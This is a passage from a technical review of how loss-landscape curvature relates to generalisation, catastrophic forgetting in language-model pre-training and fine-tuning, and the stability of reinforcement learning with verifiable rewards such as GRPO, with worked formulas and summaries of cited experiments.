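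Differences in confidence may explain part of these results. The unregularised networks fitted all of the training images, while those trained with augmentation fitted about 99%. The Fisher–Rao norm uses the gradient of the loss, which tends to zero as a network becomes certain of the training labels, so a low value can mean that the network is overconfident. In the circles experiment, every network trained for 300 epochs, which may have left a higher loss on the harder versions. Confidence can also make the loss flat around wrong answers, because the curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label, and this is as small at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) describes flat regions where a model is confidently wrong.

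### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues used SAM to train a VGG-11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly, and measured its ordinary sharpness. With batches of 100, a larger ρ lowered the sharpness and raised the test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, a larger ρ still lowered the sharpness, but test accuracy did not improve and in some runs fell slightly.

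Kaur and colleagues found that larger steps lowered sharpness and raised accuracy when batches were small. With large batches, sharpness kept falling as the step size η grew, in line with the limit of 2/η, but accuracy levelled off. Increasing the step size and batch size together lowered sharpness without affecting accuracy. Very strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered both sharpness and accuracy. Batch normalisation improved accuracy at large step sizes without consistently lowering sharpness.

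Each of these interventions changes more than sharpness. Strong dropout, for instance, could do damage that outweighs a benefit from flatness. But large steps and SAM stop helping when batches are large, even though they still reduce sharpness, which is hard to explain if low sharpness is the main reason they help. Kaur and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other measures, such as the trace.

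### Flattest solutions that memorise

Wen and colleagues used the trace, and constructed networks that have the lowest possible value and still fail on every new example. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. For squared error, the trace at a solution that fits the data is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the n training inputs. It measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, but only at the training inputs.

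Suppose each hidden unit in a two-layer ReLU network has a bias, an adjustable constant. A unit with activity h on some input and outgoing weight v adds h² + v²(d + 1) to the squared gradient. This is at least 2√(d + 1) times |hv|, by the same inequality that makes (1, 1) the flattest point on ab = 1. The contributions hv must add up to 1 or −1, so the squared gradient is at least 2√(d + 1) for every example.

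A network can reach this minimum by memorising the training set. Such a network has one hidden unit per training example, with a bias that makes the unit output zero on all other inputs, so the network outputs zero on any new input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is wrong on all of the roughly one billion inputs outside the training set. A network with four active units, which respond to the sums and differences of the first two input coordinates, has the same trace and is correct on every input.

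Whether such failures exist depends on details of the architecture:

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with a suitable training set | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A unit without a bias cannot in general isolate one example among many. For networks of such units, Wen and colleagues proved that the error of the flattest solutions is at most d/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With simplified layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden activities to a fixed length, solutions that generalise and solutions that memorise can be equally flat. SAM found one that generalises, so something other than low curvature must explain why it found that one.

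The memorising networks are consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound. Each training example needs its own unit with fairly large weights, so the squared distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to n, and the last term of the bound never becomes small. Smoothness-based bounds do not apply to these networks because any two distinct inputs differ by at least 2 in some coordinate, so a new input is never close to a training input.

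### What one can infer from a curvature measurement

Curvature directly measures how much the training loss would rise if the weights changed slightly, for example through rounding. Predicting the error on new data requires further information, such as how far the weights have moved from their starting point. Comparing solutions by curvature also requires them to have the same architecture. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that in a chain of m single weights, the sharpness of the flattest solution is roughly proportional to m, even when chains of different lengths compute the same function.

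If two networks have the same architecture, training data and training loss, a difference in their adaptive sharpness is at most weak evidence of a difference in test error. Often it mainly reflects which network was trained with the larger step size. To attribute better generalisation to flatness, one would have to change the curvature by several independent methods and find that test accuracy changes with it each time. Kaur and colleagues did not find this in their experiments.

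Low curvature is even weaker evidence that a network will generalise to data unlike its training data. The Hessian of the training loss is computed only on the training data, so it does not measure how a network trained on images of cows in fields will respond to a cow on a beach. Among the fine-tuned CLIP models, lower sharpness was even correlated with higher error on images unlike the training data. So if RLVR were found to reach flatter solutions than SFT, that would not show that it generalises better to new tasks.

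## Curvature in language-model pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

Language-model pre-training is close to one-pass training, so training and test loss are nearly equal, and flatness can do little to reduce the gap between them. Curvature can still matter after pre-training, because two models with the same loss may adapt differently to a new task and lose different amounts of their earlier abilities.

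Mini-batch noise also never vanishes in pre-training, because the same phrase can continue in different ways. Suppose a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, and the model correctly gives it a probability of p = 0.7. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that word is −0.3 when the word appears and 0.7 when it does not. The average slope is zero, but the variance is 0.21. The curvature with respect to the score, p(1 − p), is also 0.21. More generally, if all of a model's probabilities are correct, the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian.

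When a language model's predicted probabilities are correct, the covariance of its per-example gradients equals the Hessian of the loss. Mini-batch noise is then strongest in the most curved directions, like label noise at a solution with zero squared error, but it doesn't have to be added artificially. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used this persistent noise to prove that SGD on fresh text is biased towards flatter minima. The equality also makes the gradient fluctuation equal to the Hessian trace, which removes the cause of the sharpening that Xu and colleagues found in deep linear networks. It is only approximate for real models, because their probabilities are not all correct.

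### Equal pre-training loss, different abilities

Liu and colleagues compared models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides, as BERT does. Some of the training text came from an artificial grammar, for which they could compute the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They tested how well models trained on this text could identify symbols in the grammatical structure of a sentence. They tested models trained on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, on QNLI (classifying whether a sentence answers a question) and SST-2 (classifying whether a film review is positive).

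| Pre-training text and method | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on first test | Accuracy on second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Grammar, AdamW with an added objective that harms transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Grammar, lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |
| BookCorpus, AdamW with dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| BookCorpus, without dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 83.0% | 89.5% |
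| BookCorpus, without either but with SAM | 1.89 | 84.4% | 90.1% |

A hypothetical lookup-table model represents a sentence internally using only the correct word probabilities. It has the best possible loss but the worst test results, so loss alone does not determine how well a model transfers. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off.

Among grammar-trained models with 9 million to 950 million weights and losses between 3.204 and 3.208, those with a lower Hessian trace generally did better on the second test. Part of this correlation may come from model size and training time, which varied along with the trace, and curvature is hard to compare between models of different sizes. The last row of the table is closer to a causal test, because SAM deliberately lowers curvature. SAM recovered all of the accuracy lost on QNLI and about half of that lost on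 SST-2, despite a slightly higher pre-training loss. But the differences are at most 1.4 points, in a model with 330 million weights, and SAM may affect more than just curvature.

Liu and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified language of balanced brackets, the flattest of the models with minimal loss learns the most useful features for later tasks. This result would need checking for other architectures, because Wen and colleagues found flat networks that memorise their training data.

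### Measuring curvature without the Hessian

Most measurements of sharpness come from networks with around 10 million weights. The usual algorithms multiply the Hessian by a vector repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times, and much of the fast software for training language models cannot compute the second derivatives this requires. Kalra and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

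Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which moving in the direction Δ of the optimiser's next update would increase the loss. The search for η_c doubles or halves a trial step size until it has one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halves the interval between them until its ends differ by about 6%. This usually takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradients.

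On a quadratic approximation, a step of size η changes the loss by

−ηΔ·g + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient. The change returns to zero at η = 2Δ·g/(ΔᵀHΔ), so critical sharpness is approximately ΔᵀHΔ/(Δ·g). For plain gradient descent, Δ equals g and the result is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the squared gradient is split equally between them, critical sharpness is 50.5. If only 1% of it lies in the sharp direction, critical sharpness is 1.99. The measure can therefore rise because the gradient turns towards a sharp direction, even if the Hessian stays the same. In small image networks trained on full batches, it stayed nearly level while the ordinary sharpness rose, then jumped to the stability limit.

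Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more from a curated mixture, a stage called mid-training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pre-training and all of mid-training. This is progressive sharpening in a model hundreds of times larger than those in most earlier studies. However, the step size fell throughout the rise, which raised the stability limit, so it isn't possible to tell from the checkpoints how much sharpness would have risen at a constant step size.

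### Deeper and wider basins during pre-training

The early drop also appears in smaller models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights on educational web text. The sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. This explains why developers start with a small step size and raise it gradually. When Zhou and colleagues shortened this warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. Within a certain range, doubling the peak step size doubled the best warm-up length.

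Later in training, they found that the batch size affected the landscape. They trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens, at the same peak step size. Larger batches reached a lower loss, but the loss rose faster when they moved the final weights in a random direction. Zhou and colleagues call this a trade-off between depth and flatness, and explain it by treating training as a random process that has reached equilibrium. The probability of finding the weights at w is then proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ), where the noise level τ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Adding this up over a bowl-shaped basin i gives

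P(basin i) ∝ exp(−Fᵢ/τ), with Fᵢ = Lᵢ + ½τ log det Hᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the lowest loss in the basin and log det Hᵢ is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose one basin is deeper than another by 0.01 but has twice the curvature in each of 20 directions, and is otherwise the same. Its log det H is higher by 20 ln 2, or 13.9, so the two basins are equally likely at a noise level of τ ≈ 0.0014. Above that level, training is more likely to end in the wider, shallower basin.

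The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that training reaches equilibrium between basins, but training may be far too short for that. A direction with zero curvature, as along ab = 1, also makes log det H infinite. For plain SGD, the equation requires equally strong noise in every direction, but the noise of a well-trained language model should follow the Hessian. In Andreyev and Beneventano's image experiments, adding equal noise to every weight did not lower the sharpness.

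The experiment also confounds batch size with the amount of training text. Every run had the same number of steps, so the runs with the largest batches used about 160 billion tokens and those with the smallest used about 10 billion. Some of the extra depth and sharpness may come from the additional text rather than the less noisy gradients.

Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that noise controls the loss late in training. Dividing the step size by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the step size by four while multiplying the batch size by four produced nearly identical loss curves, as their theory predicts. But when they increased the batch size at different times, the loss curves all eventually merged, which they accept their theory does not fully explain. This merging agrees with the golden path hypothesis of Vyas and colleagues and is hard to reconcile with a lasting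 choice between basins.

### Why longer pre-training can increase forgetting

They recommend increasing the batch size late in training to reach a lower loss. But a lower pre-training loss does not always lead to a better model after fine-tuning. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training can improve the original model but make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect they called catastrophic overtraining.

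Curvature offers a simple explanation. Fine-tuning moves the weights by some displacement d. If the gradient of the pre-training loss is close to zero at the start, that loss rises by about

½dᵀHd = ½‖d‖²κ

where H is the Hessian of the pre-training loss and κ is its curvature along d. Forgetting therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction.

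Curvature plays a more direct role here than in theories of generalisation, and the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues is a weaker objection to it. The points (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) on the curve ab = 1 represent equivalent networks, but the same small change in the weights can raise the loss far more at the first point than at the second. Networks that are equivalent before fine-tuning can therefore respond differently to it.

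Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the explanation by pre-training models with either AdamW or SAM. They trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned each model on code, two sets of mathematics problems, instructions and music, using many step sizes. To separate forgetting from a failure to learn the new task, they compared models at equal fine-tuning loss.

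In the 60-million-weight model with the most pre-training, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after pre-training with AdamW and 0.1 after pre-training with SAM. SAM's advantage generally grew with the amount of pre-training. It was smallest for fine-tuning on instructions, possibly because they resemble web text more closely. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pre-training loss, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from SAM learning more slowly and so avoiding overtraining.

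Two changes to AdamW's step size reduced forgetting in the 60-million-weight model. One was raising the peak step size, even well above the value that gave the lowest pre-training loss. The other was lowering the step size over only the last 5% of training, although the original model was best with 20%. Both results are consistent with the stability limit on curvature.

The same interventions also reduced the damage from adding random noise to the weights and from quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. After 24 billion tokens of pre-training, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. Rounding involves no further training, so SAM's advantage cannot come only from how the models learn during fine-tuning.

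### Tests on a model with a billion weights

Because SAM needs more compute than AdamW, Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end of training. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. Before fine-tuning, the average benchmark score was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. Compared with AdamW, SAM reduced the drop in score after fine-tuning by 31% for MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, by 22% for a second mathematics set and by 35% for a set of instructions. The paper's results section lists improvements on all four fine-tuning datasets, including music, but its conclusion reports no gain on music.

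With 4-bit rounding, the average fell to 38.9 for AdamW and 40.6 for SAM. About 80% of this difference comes from one of the ten benchmarks, the mathematics test GSM8K, on which AdamW scored 21.6 and SAM scored 35.2. On the other nine, SAM's advantage averaged 0.4 points. Watts and colleagues list a single random seed for mid-training, so the size of the benefit at this scale is uncertain.

### Whether the Hessian predicts the damage

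These experiments show that the pre-training method can affect how much forgetting occurs, but not that curvature is the reason. Watts and colleagues therefore measured how far fine-tuning on code had moved the weights of the 60-million-weight models, and used the Hessian to predict the rise in pre-training loss.

The predictions were usually too high. They were close after short pre-training or with small fine-tuning steps, but much too high after long pre-training or with large steps. They were also less accurate for AdamW than for SAM, and so were least reliable for the models that forgot most. The quadratic formula works better as a rough upper limit on the damage than as a forecast, and lowering that limit does not guarantee less damage.

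They also measured κ, the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. As the explanation predicts, κ increased with the amount of pre-training, but more slowly with SAM, and was lower for models with a higher peak step size. However, each model moved in its own direction, so κ depends on both the checkpoint and its fine-tuning run. A lower κ also doesn't show whether the models moved equally far.

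The case for curvature is still stronger here than it was for test accuracy in image classification, because three different interventions (SAM, larger steps and a shorter final decay) all reduced forgetting. But the direct measurements of κ cover only one model size and one fine-tuning dataset. The evidence at a billion weights is about the effect of SAM, and the evidence at 7 billion comes from observing existing checkpoints.

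### When the gradients conflict

The quadratic explanation leaves out the gradient of the loss on old data. Kalra and colleagues included it in a second measure, relative critical sharpness, which uses the smallest step on new data that raises the loss on old data. For OLMo-2 7B, they computed updates from mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks. The curves for the tasks crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this proportion would allow the largest safe steps.

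They then trained the model on various mixtures for a billion tokens each. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest with little web text and large steps, but these settings reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The best compromise was about 60% web text with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the prediction.

Relative critical sharpness is useful for choosing data, but a high value does not necessarily mean high curvature. In the quadratic approximation, it equals ΔᵀHΔ/(Δ·g), where Δ is the update computed from the new data, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss. If Δ and g are nearly perpendicular, Δ·g is close to zero and the ratio can be very large even when the landscape is fairly flat. Adding web text to the mixture aligns Δ more closely with g, which lowers the ratio without changing the Hessian.

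### Step size during fine-tuning

Large steps in pre-training reduce later forgetting, but in fine-tuning they increase it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations from the Anthropic-HH dataset. At the same fine-tuning loss, the models fine-tuned with larger steps did worse on six tests of general ability.

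Larger steps also changed the models' internal representations more. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions in which a layer's activity varied before fine-tuning and those after it. At equal fine-tuning loss, the angle was larger for models trained with larger steps, and most of this difference arose early in the run.

They explain this by comparing how a single step changes the representations and the loss. Early in fine-tuning, the angle grew roughly in proportion to step length, while longer steps lowered the loss by less per unit of length. For example, along a line where the loss has slope −1 and curvature 1, a step of length α lowers the loss by α − ½α². A step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18, which takes 1.1 units of movement per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, which takes 2 units of movement per unit of improvement. If the landscape is similar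 at every step, reaching a given loss takes 1.8 times as much movement with the longer steps. Higher curvature makes long steps even less efficient.

Rofin and colleagues link overtraining to forgetting during fine-tuning through the decay of the step size. As the step size falls towards the end of pre-training, the model becomes sharper, and they argue that this sharpness increases forgetting. In a small two-layer model, runs that spent more time in sharp regions also lost more of the features from pre-training. This result is a correlation, whereas the evidence for the effect of the fine-tuning step size comes from changing it directly.

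The formula for forgetting uses the curvature of the pre-training loss, while the other study's argument about inefficient steps uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Large fine-tuning steps can lead to a flatter region of the fine-tuning loss and still do more damage to earlier abilities. This may have happened with the fine-tuned CLIP models that did worst on unfamiliar images.

For the LessWrong conjecture, this means low forgetting is not evidence of a preference for flat regions. Reinforcement learning often uses very small steps, which could by themselves preserve more of the original model, so a fair comparison with SFT needs to vary the step size of both methods. Watts and colleagues tested only SFT and direct changes to the weights, so they did not show whether a flatter checkpoint also forgets less during reinforcement learning.

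## Curvature and gradient noise when the training signal is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training responses, so changing the weights changes both the probability of each response and the data the model is trained on. This affects the formula for the Hessian and the sources of gradient noise.

### The Hessian of expected reward

For a single prompt, the expected reward is J = Σ π(y)R(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π(y) is the model's probability of writing y, and R(y) is the reward. Write s for ∇ log π(y), the score of a response, which is the direction that raises its log probability fastest. The gradient of π(y) is π(y)s. Differentiating again gives π(y)(s sᵀ + ∇² log π(y)), so

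∇²J = E[R(s sᵀ + ∇² log π)]

where E is an average over the model's own responses. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses this formula and credits it to earlier work from 2016 and 2019. The Hessian of the SFT loss is −E[∇² log π], averaged over the training responses instead.

If every response earned the same reward, J would be constant, so s sᵀ + ∇² log π must average to zero over the model's responses. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward therefore leaves the Hessian unchanged. Also, if the SFT responses had the same distribution as the model's own, the SFT Hessian would equal E[s sᵀ], which has no negative eigenvalues. The reward Hessian can have eigenvalues of either sign because the reward gives some responses more weight than others.

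Suppose a model can give only two answers and is right with probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is J = p. Training maximises J, so the corresponding loss is −J, whose curvature in z is −p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). SFT on the right answer has the loss −log p, whose curvature is p(1 − p).

| p | Curvature of the SFT loss | Curvature of −J |
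|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 |

The reward loss curves downwards when the model is usually wrong, and the stability limit of 2/η does not apply to downward curvature. When the model is nearly always right, the two curvatures are almost equal and both approach zero.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for models with many possible responses, of which exactly one is correct. Assuming that the logits are linear in the weights, they showed that every eigenvalue of a prompt's reward Hessian is at most a constant times p(1 − p) in size. They also estimated curvature from squared gradients in GRPO runs, and found that it had a correlation of 0.41 with the variance of the reward at the same point in training. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward,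 it takes relatively larger steps on prompts where the reward landscape is flatter.

Curvature does not fade in this way when the actions are continuous, such as the force applied by a robot's motor. The log density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ has a second derivative of −1/σ² with respect to the mean. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the expected sharpness grows in proportion to 1/σ² as a policy with this distribution narrows. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the two-answer policy is a closer analogy for them.

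### Noise from prompts and noise from responses

Reinforcement learning has noise from the choice of prompts, much as SFT has from its choice of examples, and also from the responses that the model happens to write. With n random prompts and m independent responses to each, and a baseline that does not depend on the sampled responses, the variance of the average gradient is

V_prompt/n + V_response/(nm)

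V_prompt is the variance between the exact gradients of different prompts, and V_response is the average variance between responses to the same prompt.

If the total number of responses nm is fixed, writing eight responses per prompt instead of one makes the first term eight times as large and leaves the second unchanged. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares these two settings at saved checkpoints and reports that more responses per prompt increased the variance. GRPO needs several responses per prompt to compute its baseline, so it cannot avoid this added variance. Its normalisation also makes the responses in a group depend on one another, but *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under a mild condition, the noise from responses still shrinks at least as fast as 1/m.

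The counterpart of full-batch GD is therefore an update that uses every prompt and the exact expectation over responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute this expectation exactly. Using every prompt in each update would remove the noise from prompts but not the noise from responses. Researchers can approximate the noiseless update only by sampling more responses.

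### A policy with two answers

A simple example illustrates how sampling noise can affect curvature, though it is not a finding about real models. Suppose the logit of the two-answer model is a product of two weights, so that p = σ(ab). A policy-gradient step adds ηgb to a and ηga to b, where g is the reward times the derivative of the response's log probability with respect to the logit. As with label noise, each step shrinks the imbalance a² − b² by a fraction η²g². For a fixed ab, and therefore a fixed p, a smaller imbalance means a smaller a² + b², which makes the logit less sensitive to changes in the weights.

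Without a baseline, g is 1 − p after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, so its mean square is p(1 − p)². The table compares this with other training signals. In the rows with errors, a random 10% of the labels or rewards are wrong.

| Training signal | Mean g² at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, one response, no baseline | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.000099 |
| Policy gradient, exact expectation | 0.063 | 0.0081 | 0.000098 |
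| Policy gradient, one response, 10% of rewards wrong | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.0011 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.22 | 0.079 | 0.0087 |
| SFT, all labels right | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| SFT, 10% of labels wrong | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

In reinforcement learning, the tendency towards balanced weights weakens as the policy becomes more deterministic. At p = 0.9 and above, a single sampled response gives almost the same mean square as the exact expectation, so most of the remaining effect comes from the finite step size rather than noise.

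The total effect is also limited. On average, a step without a baseline raises the logit by about ηp(1 − p)(a² + b²) and shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²p(1 − p)². The imbalance therefore shrinks by a fraction η(1 − p)/(a² + b²) per unit increase in the logit. If training starts at (2, 0), a² + b² stays near 4 or above, and the integral of 1 − p over logits from zero to infinity is ln 2. With η = 0.1, the average imbalance therefore falls by less than 2%, however long training continues.

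The gradient noise still fades when some rewards are wrong. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the right answer still gets a higher reward on average, so the expected reward keeps rising as p approaches 1. The rewards remain random, but the score of the right answer is 1 − p, so the gradient noise goes to zero as 1 − p does.

Permanent label noise in SFT, by contrast, keeps the model's predictions from becoming certain. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the SFT loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the mean of g² stays at 0.09. This halves the imbalance about every 770 steps at η = 0.1. If all the labels are right, the predictions become certain under SFT as well, and its pull fades. The contrast between the methods in this example therefore depends on whether the SFT data contain conflicting answers. Ordinary text does, since the same prompt can have many acceptable responses.

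As the success rate p approaches 1, GRPO's gradient shrinks more slowly than the unnormalised policy gradient. In a group with a fraction q of right answers, the advantages combine to give a factor g = √(q(1 − q)), whose mean square for groups of eight is ⅞p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, this is nearly 90 times the value for the unnormalised policy gradient without a baseline. But about 92% of groups at that success rate contain only right answers and so give no signal.

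In a real run, gradient noise disappears separately for each prompt. A model may solve some prompts nearly every time while still getting mixed results on others, so noise can remain in training as a whole. Developers can also choose prompts that maintain the noise. *LEEPS* (2026), for instance, describes a method that selects prompts likely to produce both right and wrong answers.

### What the example leaves out

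In RLVR, expected reward is a fixed function of the weights if the prompts and the reward rule stay fixed. The landscape can seem to move because the sample of responses used to estimate the gradient changes during training. Many implementations also take several updates on one set of responses, so the later updates use data from a slightly older policy.

GRPO usually limits these updates by clipping, which does not depend on the curvature. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probability has changed yet, so it never affects a run that takes only one update per set of responses.

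Step size and run length matter more for a slow drift towards flatness. Under plain SGD, the drift per step is proportional to η², so a step size ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many steps for the same reduction in imbalance. AdamW rescales the steps, but it still typically moves each weight by no more than about the step size per update. The smaller experiments by Ge and colleagues lasted 500 updates. At a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶, each weight would typically move by at most about 0.0015 over that run. A large part of the difference between RLVR and SFT could therefore come from how far the weights move in each run, rather than from a difference in the solutions the two methods would eventually reach.

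### Whether training reaches the stability limit

In the two-answer model with one prompt, training never oscillates, because a larger logit always brings more reward. With several prompts, an update that helps one can harm another, and the weights can begin to oscillate. This would happen in a real run only if the curvature became high enough.

No published work appears to have compared the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the reward during RLVR with the stability limit. The closest test in deep reinforcement learning is by Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simplified Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action. When an agent learned from a fixed collection of a million moves, the sharpness rose to the limit and fluctuated around it. This happened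 with three ways of collecting the moves, including one that used the changing experience of an earlier agent. When an agent learned from its own experience as it played, the sharpness levelled off below the limit, although the loss still became less stable.

A second algorithm, C51, predicts the whole distribution of future rewards and uses a cross-entropy loss. It did not clearly show the edge of stability in either setting. Its sharpness usually stayed below the limit on fixed data but went far above it when the agent learned from its own play.

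These results show that the loss and the source of the data can determine whether training reaches the limit. They are weak evidence about RLVR, because both algorithms fit predictions of reward rather than follow the gradient of expected reward. Iordan and colleagues also used gradient descent with and without momentum, not Adam.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports Hessian eigenvalues for language models trained with DPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the output layer alone, the largest eigenvalue was 149.6 and the smallest was −143.1. Downward curvature was almost as strong as upward curvature, so the weights were not at a minimum of the DPO loss, and calling the solution flat or sharp based on the largest eigenvalue would be misleading. DPO is not reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, but the reward Hessian can also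 have negative eigenvalues, so a measurement for RLVR would have to report both ends of the spectrum.

### A step-size limit for RLVR

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derived a different kind of limit. They start from the gradient gap, which is the average score of the correct responses minus the average score of the wrong ones. For a prompt with success rate J, the gradient is

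∇J = J(1 − J) × gradient gap

For the two-answer policy, the average scores with respect to the logit are 1 − p and −p, so their difference is 1 and the gradient is p(1 − p), as before.

Let Δ be the component of the gradient gap along the direction of an update, and let η_k be the update's length. To first order, the update raises the log odds of a correct response by Δη_k. The error in this approximation is at most Cη_k², where C depends on how large the scores can be and how quickly they change with the weights. An update of length up to Δ/(2C) therefore achieves at least half of the first-order improvement. Suk and Duan also constructed a problem in which updates longer than this by a constant factor drive the success rate to zero, even though every update points in a direction that should help.

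After accounting for response length, Suk and Duan found that the safe update length is roughly proportional to Δ(1 − J)/T, where J is the success rate and T is a typical response length. GRPO's updates shrink only in proportion to √(J(1 − J)) as the success rate rises. Between success rates of 50% and 99%, the safe length falls 50-fold but the length of GRPO's updates falls only fivefold, so the updates become ten times as long relative to the limit. Suk and Duan suggest that this is why training often stalls before it reaches 100%.

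This explanation is less secure than the dependence on response length. The constructed failure shows that long responses require shorter steps, but not that the factor 1 − J is necessary, since that factor appears only in the condition that guarantees success. In GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment Δη_k roughly as the theory predicts, but those runs did not test the point at which progress breaks down. The step-size limit comes from worst-case bounds, whereas at the edge of stability training drives a measured eigenvalue up to its limit.

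*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GRPO deteriorated sharply late in training on mathematics problems, even with only one update per set of responses, so old data cannot explain the decline. Updates that become too large at high success rates could have caused it, but so could other mechanisms. The same paper traces early collapse on a number puzzle to responses to which the model already assigned very high probability.

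### Tracking curvature along the update

In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) came closer to measuring curvature during RLVR. For a planned update d, they estimated the change in expected reward as ∇J·d + ½dᵀHd, where H is the reward Hessian. They also estimated ½dᵀFd, which approximates the KL divergence between the model before and after the update. Here F is the average of s sᵀ over tokens sampled from the model. Both estimates use only the output layer. Even that layer has over 100 million weights, so they computed the matrices' effect along d alone instead of storing them.

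In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with a step size five times the usual one and batches a twelfth of the usual size. With GRPO and two related methods, the model learned faster at first, then collapsed to well below its original accuracy. The study's own method, CAPO, ignores tokens whose predicted effect on the reward or the policy falls outside set bounds. It remained stable while rejecting fewer than 8% of tokens, and matched standard GRPO's accuracy on the training benchmark with a thirtieth of the responses.

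The usual settings therefore seem to keep RLVR away from a nearby instability, but the experiment doesn't show that this instability is the one at 2/η. The unstable runs had large peaks in ½dᵀFd, which grows with the square of the update's length, so making the updates five times as long raises it 25-fold even if the landscape is no more curved. Melo and colleagues also changed the step size and batch size together, so noisier gradients may have contributed to the collapse. Dividing ½dᵀFd by the squared length of the update would separate curvature from movement, and Kalra and colleagues' critical sharpness would be a practical way to compare curvature with the step size in a model this large.

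### Splitting good and bad responses

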